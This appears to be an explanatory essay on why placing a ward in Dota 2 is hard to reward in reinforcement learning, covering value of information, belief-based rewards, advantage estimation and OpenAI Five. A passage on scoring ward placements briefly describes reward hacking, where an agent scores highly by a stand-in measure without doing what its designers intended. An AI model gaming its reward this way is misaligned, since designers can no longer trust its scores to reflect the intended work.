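# Sparse and delayed rewards for game-playing agents: why placing a ward is hard to reward

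## Wards, fog of war and the terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards rather than by being shown the right moves. Learning is easiest when a reward soon follows the action that earned it. In many tasks, the reward comes only at the end or long after the action, with many other actions in between, some of them by other agents. This happens in team games such as Dota 2 and League of Legends, where players place wards, small items that let their team see part of the map for a limited time. A ward does no damage, and almost all of its benefit comes later, through what teammates do with the view, so it is hard to decide what reward the player who placed it should get, and when.

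### The match and the fog

Two teams of five play a match of Dota 2, and each player controls one character, called a hero. The average match lasts 45 minutes, according to OpenAI (2018), which trained a team of agents called OpenAI Five to play the game. Each team tries to destroy the Ancient, a building in the middle of the other team's base. *Off The Beaten Lane* (Cook, Summerville and Colton, 2017) explains that three paths called lanes join the two bases, and that computer-controlled creatures walk along them and fight where they meet. Towers stand along each lane. Only the outermost tower still standing in a lane can take damage, and the Ancient can take none until one of the three innermost towers has fallen, so a team has to work its way inwards. Heroes collect gold, which buys better items, and experience, which makes them stronger. Some of both comes from neutral creatures in the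 jungle, the forest between the lanes.

A team can see only the ground near its own units, buildings and wards. Fog of war covers the rest of the map and hides any enemy heroes there. When an opponent walks out of a lane and into the fog, the team has to guess whether he is going home to heal or circling round to ambush someone. In chess and Go, by contrast, both players see the whole board.

### What a ward does

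In Dota 2, a player lifts the fog of war by planting an observer ward, which gives the whole team sight of the ground within 1,600 map units, except where trees or higher ground block the view. Observer wards are free, since Valve removed their price in an update, but the supply is limited. According to a Red Bull guide, each team gets two wards at the start, one more every 135 seconds, and never more than four at a time. At that rate, a 45-minute match supplies about 22 wards per team. If a team planted each ward as it arrived and lost none, two or three would be standing at any moment.

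Valve keeps changing the rules of Dota 2, including how long a ward lasts. Cook and colleagues gave seven minutes in 2017. The current figure appears to be six minutes. Owen H's *Ultimate Guide to Vision and Warding in Dota 2* gives 360 seconds, as does an item description reproduced on the Dota 2 Wiki. Valve released a very large update, 7.42, on 18 November 2026. Melee heroes now do double damage to wards, according to Championat's *Dota 2 получила большой патч 7.42*, a Russian summary of the changes. Neither that summary nor Adam's *Dota 2 Patch 7.42* (2026) reports any change to a ward's lifetime.

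Many observer wards are destroyed before their six minutes are up. A planted ward is invisible to the enemy, but the enemy can buy a sentry ward, which reveals invisible things close to it and gives no other sight. The enemy can then destroy the observer ward for gold, and the reward grows as the match goes on. Valve settled this small credit assignment problem with a rule that gives the gold to the player who bought the detection, no matter who destroys the ward. The rule covers only the removal of wards, and the game makes no comparable payment to a player whose ward led to a kill.

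In human teams, supports place most of the wards. Cook and colleagues divide heroes roughly into supports, who are strong early, and cores, who become strong later, after gathering gold. Owen H, who plays support at a high level, calls buying and placing wards the support's main job, though he wants cores to help. Among the scripted computer players that Valve supplies with the game, heroes are also more likely to buy wards the more of a support they are. These computer players place wards in their own jungle, sometimes in the enemy's, and where power-ups appear, and they avoid places that look too dangerous.

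A team that is ahead tends to place wards deep in enemy territory to see which enemy cores are collecting gold alone and can be ambushed, while a team that is behind places them near its own base to warn of attacks. Owen H describes a core who is 2,000 gold short of an important item and wants a few quiet minutes to earn it. A defensive ward may let him finish without dying. If it works, he sees the ambush coming and leaves, and the match log shows only a few more minutes of ordinary play.

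The value of a spot depends partly on whether opponents expect a ward there, so there is no fixed list of best spots to memorise. Cliffs give the widest view, so opponents check them first. Owen H reports that the best supports switch between cliffs and spots that have a poorer view but are harder to find. Cook and colleagues write that professional teams study where particular opponents like to place their wards.

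### Policy, return and advantage

A reinforcement-learning agent plays in steps. At each step it receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, which is a number and very often zero. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In modern systems the policy is a neural network that turns what the agent has observed into a probability for each possible action, and training adjusts the network to increase the total reward.

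Under fog of war, the agent receives only the part of the game state that its team can see. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) note that in such settings the policy has to work from the history of observations and actions. Placing a ward is an unusual action because it hardly changes the game itself but does change what the team will observe for the next few minutes.

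The agent does not try to maximise the next reward but the return, the sum of rewards from the present moment on. Later rewards usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Suppose each step lasts one minute and γ = 0.9. A support plants a ward and receives no immediate reward. Three minutes later the team catches an enemy hero in the area the ward reveals, for a reward of 10, and two minutes after that it destroys a tower, for a reward of 5. All other rewards are zero. The rewards add up to 15, but the discounted return from the moment of planting is 0.9³ × 10 + 0.9⁵ × 5 ≈ 7.29 + 2.95 = 10.24.

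The discount factor also determines how far ahead rewards matter. A convenient measure is the horizon, the step length divided by (1 − γ), which is ten minutes in the example. Agents for real games act several times a second, so they need a γ much closer to 1. OpenAI used values up to 0.9997, at which a reward loses half its weight in about five minutes.

A value function is the agent's learned prediction of the return from a given state, averaged over the ways the game might go. The advantage of an action is how much the actual return exceeds that prediction. If the value function predicted 9 just before the support planted the ward, the advantage is 10.24 − 9 = 1.24. Because this is positive, training makes planting a ward in similar situations somewhat more likely. If the prediction had been 11, the advantage would have been −0.76 and training would have made planting a ward somewhat less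 likely, even though the ward and the kill were the same. A single match gives only a noisy estimate of an action's advantage, and the agent learns from the average over many matches.

### Exploration, credit assignment, specification

An agent may fail to learn to use wards for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies. It may never try placing one (exploration). It may try and be unable to tell that the ward helped (credit assignment). Or nobody may be able to write down a score for using wards well (specification). People tend to attribute the failure to "sparse rewards" without distinguishing these problems. Each can occur without the other two, as some slightly artificial cases show.

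Exploration can be a problem even when rewards are neither delayed nor uncertain. Suppose the agent received a reward equal to a ward's eventual value the moment it placed the ward. An untrained agent might still never learn to ward well, because it chooses more or less at random, and OpenAI counted about 1,000 valid actions for a hero at an average moment. It will probably drop some wards at its own feet, but random choices will almost never lead it to fetch a ward, carry it past the enemy, plant it in a useful spot deep in the enemy jungle and preferably get out alive. Meanwhile, it learns that killing creatures in the lane earns rewards, does more of that, and tries other things less and less.

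If the referee is removed and the agent is rewarded only for winning the match, nobody disputes the score, since winning is the point of the game. If a script also forces the support to plant every ward it can get, at random spots all over the map, the agent tries everything many times. The remaining problem is credit assignment. The win arrives perhaps half an hour after a given ward, and any decision in between may have contributed to it. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy task in which the agent makes several choices in a row and only the first determines whether it gets the reward. After a success, the same reward follows both the first choice and the irrelevant later ones. Repetition eventually separates them, because the irrelevant choices occur as often before failures as before successes, but the number of repetitions needed can be enormous when each action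 affects the result only slightly.

Suppose that in the minute-by-minute example, the support takes an aimless step to the left one minute after planting the ward. The return from that step is 0.9² × 10 + 0.9⁴ × 5, or about 11.4, which is more than the ward's 10.24 because the step comes closer to the kill. A good value function would correct for this by predicting a higher return once the ward is up, but it first has to learn that wards are valuable, which is the original problem.

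Credit must also be assigned to the right player. Pignatelli and colleagues restrict their survey to credit over time for a single agent and leave aside which agent in a group deserves it. A ward involves both problems, since the support places it and another hero usually makes the kill that follows.

A practice exercise can isolate the problem of specification. A trainer puts an agent on a map with a stock of wards, lets it try every spot, and scores each placement immediately, so the agent knows which action each score belongs to. The trainer still has to decide what to score. Area revealed is easy to compute, but it favours the cliffs where opponents look first. Survival time favours corners that nobody visits. Any such stand-in leaves room for reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly without doing what its designers wanted. Valve's scripted players do not solve this problem either.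 Their rules send a hero to plausible places, which is enough for a passable ward, but provide no way to tell which of two plausible wards was better.

Dota 2 is unusual in that the game as a whole has no specification problem. A team wins by destroying the other team's Ancient, so the winner is clear. The problem arises when agents learn too slowly from a reward for winning and designers add rewards for earlier events, because each added reward reflects a designer's claim about what good play is. Attempts to ease credit assignment or exploration therefore often create specification problems.

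### Sparse, delayed and rare

"Sparse", "delayed" and "rare" also get mixed up. Rewards are sparse when they are zero at almost every step. A reward is delayed when it comes some time after the action that caused it. An action is rare when the agent seldom takes it.

A reward can be frequent and still delayed. If designers reward an agent for every piece of gold, it receives rewards constantly, because heroes get some gold merely for being in the match and more for each creature they kill. But the gold from an ambush that a ward made possible still arrives minutes after the ward was placed, among rewards unrelated to it. An action can also be rare and rewarded immediately. Few decisions in a match lead to destroying an enemy ward, but the gold for destroying one arrives at once. The clearest example is the blow that destroys the Ancient. It happens once a match, and it is rewarded immediately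 even if the agent is rewarded only for winning, the sparsest reward the game offers.

Placing a ward is a rare action. OpenAI estimated that each hero makes about 20,000 decisions in an average match. That is roughly 100,000 for a team, and about 22 of these can place a ward. The benefit is nearly always delayed. Whether the reward is also sparse depends on the designers. They can reward gold and kills throughout the match, so that the agent gets feedback at almost every moment, but wards will still be rare and their benefits will come no sooner.

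## What a ward is worth, and why that depends on later play

A ward gives a team information, and decision theory has a standard way to put a number on information. Ronald Howard introduced it in *Information Value Theory* (1966), with the example of a construction company that could pay a spy to learn the lowest rival bid before making its own. The value of information is the average result of deciding after the signal, minus the best average result of deciding without it:

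value of information = Σₒ P(o) · maxₐ E[U | a, o] − maxₐ E[U | a]

Here o is the signal, P(o) its probability, a the action, U the result, and E an average over whatever remains unknown. In the first term the decision-maker picks the best action for each signal, while in the second they must pick one action for all cases. A signal has no value if it would never change the action.

### A core at the edge of the fog

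Suppose a core is gathering gold next to a dark stretch of jungle, and an attack comes with probability 0.2. The reward for staying is +1 if no attack comes and −6 if one does. The reward for retreating is 0 either way. Without a ward, the average reward for staying is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4, so the best choice is to retreat and get 0. With a ward that reveals every attack in time to retreat, the core can stay when the ward shows nobody and retreat when it shows an enemy. This raises the average reward from 0 to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so the ward is worth 0.8.

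A core who stays no matter what the ward shows averages −0.4 with or without it, so the same ward in the same spot is worth 0 to him. It is also worth 0 to a core who always retreats.

| Average result | Always retreats | Always stays | Stays unless he sees an attack coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ward | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Ward | 0 | −0.4 | 0.8 |

(Without a ward, the core in the last column never sees an attack coming, so he always stays.)

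The 0.8 comes entirely from the minutes when no enemy comes. A core who used to retreat gains 1 each time the ward shows nobody, because he can safely stay. He gains nothing when an enemy does come, because he would have retreated anyway. A core who used to stay would gain 1.2 by acting on what the ward shows, all of it from avoided attacks, but he could have gained 0.4 of that without a ward by always retreating.

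Real wards miss some attacks. If a ward reveals only a fraction q of attacks and never gives a false alarm, a core who trusts it averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 6 × (1 − q) = 1.2q − 0.4. At q = 0.5 that is 0.2. Below q = 1/3 the average is negative, and the core does better to ignore the ward and retreat. A ward that reveals a quarter of all attacks is therefore worth nothing here, because seeing no attack is too weak a reason to stay.

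### Neither half pays alone

A new team might well settle in the top left of the table, with no wards and a core who has learned to keep out of the dark. Adding a ward then changes nothing, and teaching the core to stay until he sees danger lowers the team's result by 0.4. The team gains only if it makes both changes. If the support also gives up 0.1 in gold to make the trip, adding a ward alone lowers the team's result, so an agent that learns by small improvements may learn to stop placing wards.

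A ward can be worth placing even if the core doesn't always respond to what it reveals. If he reacts to a fraction q of the attacks that a perfect ward reveals, the team again averages 1.2q − 0.4, minus 0.1 for the trip. He has to react to more than about 42% of them for the team to do better than it did by hiding.

Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one in a few attempts. In one of their tests, the agent moves around a grid with four coloured buses whose destinations change from task to task. Touching a map on the grid reveals all the destinations. The agent gets one round to explore, then a second in which it has to reach a goal and loses 0.1 reward for every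 step.

Two existing methods that learned how to act in both rounds from final performance, IMPORT and E-RL², did exactly as well as an agent with no chance to explore. Their agents walked to the goal without ever reading the map. A third method, VariBAD, took longer to reach the same poor level. Early in training, an agent that has read the map does not yet know how to use the buses, so reading it brings no reward. The agent then reads the map less often, so it has fewer chances to learn how the map helps.

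The trap is worse when gathering information lowers an agent's immediate reward. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) gave agents 100 pulls on a slot machine with several arms. The first arm always gave a reward of 0.5. The others averaged 0 across machines, but the best arm on a machine could reliably beat 0.5 once the agent had found it. Four of five training runs of RL², a widely used method, produced an agent that pulled only the first arm, for exactly 50 points. RL² did well when Norman and Clune cut the first arm's reward to 0, so that agents no longer gave up reward by trying the others. In a maze where an untried target was more likely to hurt than help, RL² and another method, VariBAD, both produced agents that spun in place.

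Norman and Clune's remedy is to train two policies, one that only explores and one that only collects reward. They reward the exploring policy when the collecting policy does better afterwards, so its reward is close to the value of the information it finds. The method averaged about 128 points on the slot machine. But the exploring policy is not penalized for what it loses along the way, which Norman and Clune list as a safety limitation. A support trained like this might readily die to plant a ward.

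In these experiments, a single agent explores and then profits. With a ward, a support usually places it and a core profits. If each hero is rewarded for his own gold, the support in the example gets −0.1 for a ward that earns the core 0.8. If the five heroes split the team's result equally, the support gets 0.14, which has the right sign, but his reward also depends on everything the other four do. Some algorithms try to separate one teammate's contribution by estimating what would have happened without his action.

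The deadlock is probably milder for wards than for the map and the buses. Heroes can see nearby enemies without a ward, so an agent can learn to run from a visible enemy long before it learns to place wards. Its first useful ward can then reveal an enemy it already knows to run from. The agent still has to learn to stay when a watched area is empty. This requires distinguishing an empty view from no view at all, which it gets less practice at before it has wards in the jungle.

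### Deaths that do not happen

When the ward reveals an attack and the core leaves, he earns no gold and does not die. A reward function that gives +1 for gold and −6 for a death therefore gives nothing at that moment, and no event occurs that could trigger a bonus for the ward. The penalty for dying still has some effect, because teams that use wards die less often over many matches and a value function can learn the difference. But this is only a difference between averages, which also reflect every other reason heroes die.

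Opponents who expect a ward may stop attacking the area altogether. The core then stays and earns 1 every time, whereas without wards he would have got 0. Warding is therefore worth 1, more than the 0.8 in the original example, even though the ward never reveals anyone. An analyst who put the attack rate from these matches, zero, into Howard's formula would find that the core can earn 1 with or without a ward, and would conclude that the ward is worth nothing.

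The formula is wrong here because it assumes a fixed probability of attack. An opponent's decision to attack depends on what he thinks the team can see. Observer wards are invisible to opponents, so they can deter an attack only if the opponent suspects they are there. A team known for warding a river crossing may keep some of this deterrent effect for a while after it stops placing wards there.

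Young and Belmonte (2020), in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, analyse this kind of response mathematically, though they do not discuss wards. In one game, player B chooses among three options and player A tries to guess the choice. If the guess is correct, B loses 1, 2 or 4 points to A, depending on the option. If it is wrong, no points change hands. With no further information, both players pick the options with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Young and Belmonte then let A pay for a chance to learn B's choice before guessing. Paying more increases the chance, and B knows that A can do this.

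As the price of the information falls, A buys more of it over some price ranges, while over others A's chance of an answer stays the same and B moves to safer options. B gives up the 4-point option completely when A still gets an answer only one time in five. From then on, a record of the games would contain no case in which the information exposed this most dangerous move. The result describes equilibrium in a game played once by players who calculate perfectly. Dota 2 players do not, but the result shows that a fairly unreliable source of information can be enough to deter a dangerous move.

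### When opponents learn the spot

Young and Belmonte also find that information is worth nothing against an opponent who always does the same thing, because the player already knows the best reply. In the example, a ward is likewise worth nothing if the opponents never attack or always attack. If they attack with probability p, a perfect ward is worth 6p when p is below 1/7 and 1 − p when it is above. Its value peaks at about 0.86 when p = 1/7, where staying and retreating are equally good without a ward. The value of a ward therefore depends on how the opponents play as well as on how the team uses what it sees.

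A ward's value also depends on whether opponents find it. Replays of Dota 2 matches are public and record where players placed their wards and how heroes moved. Cook and colleagues propose using this data to build a tool that predicts where a team will place its wards in its next match. Suppose opponents check a favourite spot and destroy the ward there a fraction r of the time. If the core notices that the area has gone dark and retreats, the ward is worth 0.8 × (1 − r). If he does not notice and assumes he is safe, it is worth 1.2 × (1 − r) − 0.4 on average, so he would be better off without wards once opponents find more than two thirds of them.

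An agent may learn from thousands of matches that a certain cliff is a good place for a ward just as its opponents learn to check there. Scores for ward spots based on old matches can become outdated for the same reason.

Information can never have negative value for a single decision-maker facing chance, because he can ignore it. This guarantee doesn't hold when there are opponents. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) proves that practically every game can have a negative value of information for a player, unless the allowed changes to the game are restricted in advance. A ward might have negative value if it moves an attack elsewhere. If opponents know that a team can see the river, they may go round it and hit a tower that the team needed more than the river.

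### Rewarding what a team knows

The usual mathematical model for acting under fog is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, the agent's actions change a hidden state, and the agent gets some information about that state from its observations. It can keep a belief, which is a probability for each possible state of the game, and update it by Bayes' rule after every observation. In the example, the belief is a single number, the probability b of an attack, which starts at 0.2.

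The reward in a POMDP is a function r(s, a) of the true state s and action a. A planted ward is part of the state, so designers can reward a team for having one. They cannot directly reward what the team has learned, because its beliefs can be quite different even when the state and action are the same. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of searching for a hidden object. A searcher who has looked everywhere except one place knows where the object is without having seen it, but a reward based on the current state and action cannot reflect that knowledge. Similarly, a team with wards on three empty paths may be able to infer that the missing enemy is on the fourth.

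Information still has value in an ordinary POMDP, but only indirectly. Staying gives an average reward of 1 − 7b and retreating gives 0, so the best the core can expect at belief b is V(b) = max(0, 1 − 7b). A perfect ward changes a belief of 0.2 to 0 with probability 0.8 and to 1 with probability 0.2. The average of V over those two beliefs is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, while V(0.2) = 0. The difference, 0.8, is again the value of information. It exists because the graph of V bends where the best action changes. If one action were best at every belief, the graph would be a straight line and the difference would be zero.

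A perfect planner rewarded only for winning would therefore place wards exactly when they help. A learning agent has a harder task, because its reward does not change at the moment its knowledge improves. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) makes the related point that rewards defined on states deal with uncertainty "only indirectly".

Araya-López and colleagues therefore define the reward on the belief itself, as ρ(b, a), and call the resulting model a ρ-POMDP. A common choice is negative entropy, shifted so that complete ignorance scores zero:

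ρ(b) = log₂ N + Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s)

N is the number of possible states and b(s) is the probability of state s. With two states, attack or no attack, a belief that gives an attack a probability of 0.2 scores about 0.28 and certainty scores 1, so a ward that removes all uncertainty raises the score by about 0.72. The agent gets this reward as soon as the ward shows whether anyone is coming, without waiting for a kill or an escape. Araya-López and colleagues prove that when ρ is convex, as it is here, V is also convex, and planning methods for ordinary POMDPs can be used with a bounded error.

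They also raise the objection that information is always a means to an end, so a well-posed problem should reward only the end. They answer that designers sometimes separate the search for information from its use, as in surveillance, where nobody can say beforehand what the watchers will find or what should be done about it. That is a fair answer for surveillance, but Dota 2 has a clear end, so a reward for knowledge in a match can only be a stand-in for better decisions or an aid to learning them. Others have used belief-based rewards as such an aid in problems with sparse rewards, according to *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces*.

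Lower uncertainty is not a very good stand-in for a ward's value. A ward scores the same 0.72 for a core who will stay whatever he sees, even though it is worth nothing to him. Suppose an enemy support has gone home to heal and is equally likely to be on the left or the right of his fountain. A ward that showed which side he was on would score 1, more than the ward that could save the core's life, even though no decision would depend on it.

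Designers can mix the two kinds of reward. *Multi-Robot Active Information Gathering with Periodic Communication* (2017) does this for teams of robots by subtracting α times a measure of uncertainty from the expected ordinary reward, where α sets how much knowledge counts. But α gives useful and useless knowledge the same weight. If the support's trip lowers the reward by 0.1, α has to exceed about 0.14 for the knowledge term alone to offset that loss when the ward is useful, and at that weight it also offsets the loss for the useless ward at the fountain.

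The robot paper raises a further difficulty: a team member usually cannot work out the team's joint belief from its own history. Dota 2 eases this by showing every player what the team's wards reveal, but players still have to remember it and draw their own conclusions.

DREAM, a method from Liu and colleagues, rewards only relevant knowledge. It first trains an agent that is told which problem it faces, and compresses this description to little more than what the agent needs to act well. It then rewards a separate exploring policy for each step that makes the compressed description easier to predict. Several earlier methods instead reward an agent for learning to predict everything around it. On the grid, DREAM learned to read the map, and in another version of the grid it ignored some grey buses that never led anywhere useful.

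The equivalent in Dota 2 would be to train cores with the fog lifted, find out which hidden facts change their play, and reward supports for revealing those facts. This would also avoid the chicken-and-egg problem, because the cores would learn to use the information before anyone had to gather it. The method would be harder to apply than on the grid, where the buses' destinations stay fixed throughout a problem. Enemy heroes keep moving, and they move differently once they suspect a ward.

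## How delay and rarity weaken the learning signal

Designers could give no reward for knowledge and let the agents discover what wards are for from ordinary events such as gold gains and deaths. The agents would then have to learn through small adjustments to a neural network, using evidence that arrives minutes late and concerns a tiny share of their decisions.

### One ward, one update

A support plants a ward at minute 10. At minute 13 the ward shows an enemy closing in on the core, so the core leaves and survives. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's paper on the finished system, reports that OpenAI Five chose an action every 0.133 seconds. At that pace, the support plants the ward at step 4,500, and the core would have died 1,350 steps later, at step 5,850. Suppose, for simplicity, that a death gives every hero on the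 team a reward of −1, that nothing else in these minutes brings a reward or penalty, and that a core who works in this area without a ward dies at minute 13 in one of every five matches.

The agents play with their current policy and record every observation, action and reward. Training then estimates an advantage for each action and changes the network's weights, θ, in proportion to

Σₜ Âₜ · ∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

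Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave the action it took at step t, and ∇θ log π is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. Âₜ is the estimated advantage, and the whole sum is the policy gradient. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, list several quantities that could replace Âₜ, including the total reward, and explain that the advantage gives almost the least noisy update.

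Nobody died, so the return from step 4,500 is 0. The value function was trained mostly on matches without a ward in this spot, so it predicts −0.2 × 0.37, or about −0.074, where 0.37 is the weight a reward keeps after three minutes at a discount factor of about 0.9993. The ward's advantage is 0 − (−0.074) = 0.074, which makes placing a ward slightly more likely.

The update would have been the same if no enemy had come, because the return would again have been 0. It would also have been the same if the support had spent minute 10 hitting creatures in the lane and the core had happened to survive, as it does in four out of five matches without a ward. In the fifth, the core dies and hitting creatures gets −0.37 + 0.074, or about −0.29, which brings its average to zero. The ward differs only in that the −0.29 never follows it, and the agent can detect this only by comparing many matches.

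The five heroes also take about 6,750 actions between minute 10 and minute 13. As long as the value function doesn't account for the ward, nearly all of these actions get a positive advantage from the same survival, and the later ones get a larger advantage than the ward did. A core can survive for many reasons besides a ward. Pignatelli and colleagues use the term breadth for cases where many routes lead to the same result, and they treat it as a separate obstacle from delay.

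OpenAI Five used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a version of this method that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, which OpenAI chose to be 20%, in one round of updates. The agent therefore can't learn much from one lucky ward and has to see the benefit repeatedly.

### Horizon and half-life

OpenAI described its discount factors in 2018 by their half-life, the delay after which a reward keeps half its weight. Berner and colleagues instead use the horizon, the delay after which a reward keeps 1/e, or about 37%, of its weight. The half-life is about 69% of the horizon (the exact factor is the natural logarithm of 2). The 2018 post's half-lives of 46 seconds and five minutes correspond to horizons of 67 seconds and about seven and a half minutes.

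The table shows how much of the reward for a result at minute 13, and for a win at minute 45, remains after discounting back to the ward at minute 10, at some of the horizons OpenAI used.

| Horizon | γ | Half-life | Weight after 3 minutes | Weight after 35 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.9978 | 42 seconds | 5% | practically 0 |
| 180 seconds | 0.9993 | 2 minutes | 37% | 0.001% |
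| 360 seconds | 0.9996 | 4 minutes | 61% | 0.3% |
| 840 seconds | 0.9998 | 10 minutes | 81% | 8% |

These horizons were very long for the time. The longest half-life in the original PPO paper was half a second, according to OpenAI's post.

A late win is worth as much as an early one, so discounting isn't part of the game. Schulman and colleagues treat γ as a way to reduce noise. The further a reward lies in the future, the more other events have influenced it, so giving it less weight removes much of that random variation. It also shrinks any real effect that takes longer than the horizon to appear, and more data doesn't correct this bias. With a horizon of 60 seconds, an agent would undervalue the ward in the example by a factor of 20.

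### Why the credit has to come through the value function

At a horizon of 180 seconds, 37% of the signal seems enough to learn from. But OpenAI Five did not compute advantages from the full return, as the example did. It used generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, the method that Schulman and colleagues introduced. GAE starts from the change in outlook over a single step:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

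V is the value function. If the reward plus the new prediction comes to more than the old prediction, things have gone better than expected and δ is positive. The advantage is a weighted sum of these surprises:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + (γλ)³δₜ₊₃ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the predictions in the middle cancel and the sum equals the actual return minus V(sₜ), as in the example. At λ = 0, only the first surprise counts. A lower λ makes the estimate less noisy because it leaves out most of what happens later, but it also makes the estimate depend more on the value function's predictions.

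OpenAI used λ = 0.95. A surprise 1,350 steps later contributes to the ward's advantage estimate with a weight of (γλ)^1350, which is about 3 × 10⁻³¹. The weight halves every 1.8 seconds and falls to 2% after ten seconds. Lengthening the discount horizon hardly helps, because even with no discounting, the weight is 0.95^1350, or about 10⁻³⁰.

The machines that played the matches sent their data in pieces of 256 steps, or 34 seconds, so the computation never reached minute 13. The value function's prediction at the end of each piece stood in for the rest of the match. Berner and colleagues judged that this lost little, since λ = 0.95 had already made anything later irrelevant.

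So nearly all the credit for a ward has to come from the value function. If it has learned that this position is better with a ward than without, it predicts −0.074 just before the support plants the ward and 0 just after. The first surprise, δ, is 0.074, and the ward gets its full credit immediately. Schulman and colleagues show that this holds in general, using a response function that gives an action's effect on the expected reward at each later step. For the ward, this function is zero until step 1,350, where it jumps to 0.2. If designers replace the rewards with the surprises δ from an exact value function, the whole response moves to the step when the agent acted.

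If the value function has not learned what wards do, its prediction barely changes when the support places one, so the ward's advantage is about zero. The prediction rises only at minute 13, when the core walks away from a place where cores often die. GAE gives the credit to the actions of the last few seconds, which are mostly the core's retreat, so the core learns to run from visible enemies without the support learning to place wards.

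### How the value function could find out

Berner and colleagues trained a predictor of the team's chance of winning in much the same way as their value function. If a piece of data contained the end of the match, they used the actual result as the target. Otherwise they used the network's own prediction at the end of the piece. A value function trained this way learns backwards through the match in stages. It first has to learn that the ward makes a core safer in the half-minute before an attack, then that the ward also improves the half-minute before that, and so on through five or six pieces until it reaches minute 10. Any error at one stage becomes part of the target for the next.

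Two things make the value of a ward easier to learn. OpenAI Five's inputs include the wards on the map, so the value function can account for a ward without any memory of its being planted. And though planting takes a single step, a ward that lasts its full six minutes is present for 2,700 steps. The training data therefore includes plenty of positions with wards, though many come from the same few minutes of the same match and add little new evidence.

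However, the value function has to detect a small difference. Suppose returns vary from match to match with a standard deviation of 3, in units of one death. If ignoring the ward makes the value function wrong by 0.074, this adds a squared error of about 0.005 to a variance of 9. Accounting for the ward would therefore reduce the total error by about 0.06%, far less than accounting for kills and gold would.

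OpenAI's win predictor shows that a match's result can be used to train estimates of earlier moments, and Berner and colleagues found it reasonably accurate. In one match against the world champions, they single out the loss of three heroes at about minute 5 and the killing of three opponents at about minute 18 as the moments that changed its estimate most. Any spectator would notice events that large, so they don't show whether the network could also distinguish a well-warded river from an unwarded one.

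### When the predictions are wrong

According to Schulman and colleagues, a λ below 1 introduces bias only if the value function is inaccurate. In their experiments on balancing a pole and teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk, a λ between about 0.92 and 0.99 worked best. The robot acted every hundredth of a second for at most 20 seconds at a time, and a bad step soon made it fall, so its value function had to predict much less far ahead.

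Work on language models shows what can happen when the reward is far away and the value function is poor. A language model writes a long solution to a maths problem one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gets a reward only for the final answer. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained a model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. With the usual λ of 0.95, the weight of the final reward was essentially zero for early tokens. The value function was also initially biased in favour of early tokens, so the model learned to write shorter solutions and got worse.

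Yuan and colleagues made two fixes: they pretrained the value function on solutions from a fixed policy, and then trained it on full returns (λ = 1) while keeping a lower λ for the policy. The score rose from 5.6 to 49.0. This suggests that policy updates with a short horizon can work if the value function accounts for rewards far enough ahead. A maths problem is an easier case than placing a ward, though, because there are no opponents and only the model's own tokens affect the text.

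Value functions for such models can also distinguish success from failure too late. *SPPO* (2026) compares the predictions for correct and incorrect solutions and reports that they separate only near the end of the text. The equivalent in Dota 2 would be a value function whose estimate drops only once the attacker is next to the core.

One remedy is to raise λ. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) describes a rule that raises it for longer sequences, because a fixed λ makes early steps depend increasingly on the value function's predictions as the sequence grows. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) tests the same rule, λ = 1 − 1/(αL), where L is the number of steps and α is a constant. A fixed λ of 0.99 learned the training problems fastest, but its performance on new ones then declined. Setting λ to 1 avoided the decline but slowed learning, and the rule with α = 0.4 gave the best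 compromise. For a Dota 2 match of 20,000 steps, the rule would set λ to 0.999875. A result three minutes after a ward is placed would then count directly towards the credit for placing it with a weight of 31%, instead of 3 × 10⁻³¹.

That would bring back the noise of everything else that happens in those three minutes. It would also require longer pieces of data, which had already caused problems for OpenAI. Early in the project, its machines played whole matches before sending any data for training. By then the data was up to several hours old, the policy had changed thousands of times, and updates based on the old data were "often useless or destructive".

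When OpenAI trained a second Dota 2 agent, called Rerun, from scratch with the final version of its system, the agent's skill dropped as it began to use Divine Rapier, a powerful item that either team can pick up after its owner dies. With the item banned, the agent's skill kept rising. Berner and colleagues suspect that the item made rewards so variable that the value function became unreliable, though they didn't test this explanation.

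### How many matches a ward needs

Even a method that gave wards the right credit on average would have to find it among the random differences between matches. Consider the simplest possible experiment. In half the matches, chosen at random, a team plants a particular ward, and in the other half it doesn't. The experimenter counts wins. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each half needs about

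n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

matches, where p is the chance of winning, about 0.5 for equal teams, and d is the difference the ward makes. If the ward raises the chance of winning by 1 percentage point, n is about 39,000. At half a point it is about 157,000, because halving the effect quadruples the number of matches.

Both effect sizes are assumptions, but their order of magnitude seems reasonable. If each of a team's roughly 22 wards added a full percentage point to its chance of winning, and the effects added up, the team would beat an equal team without wards 72% of the time.

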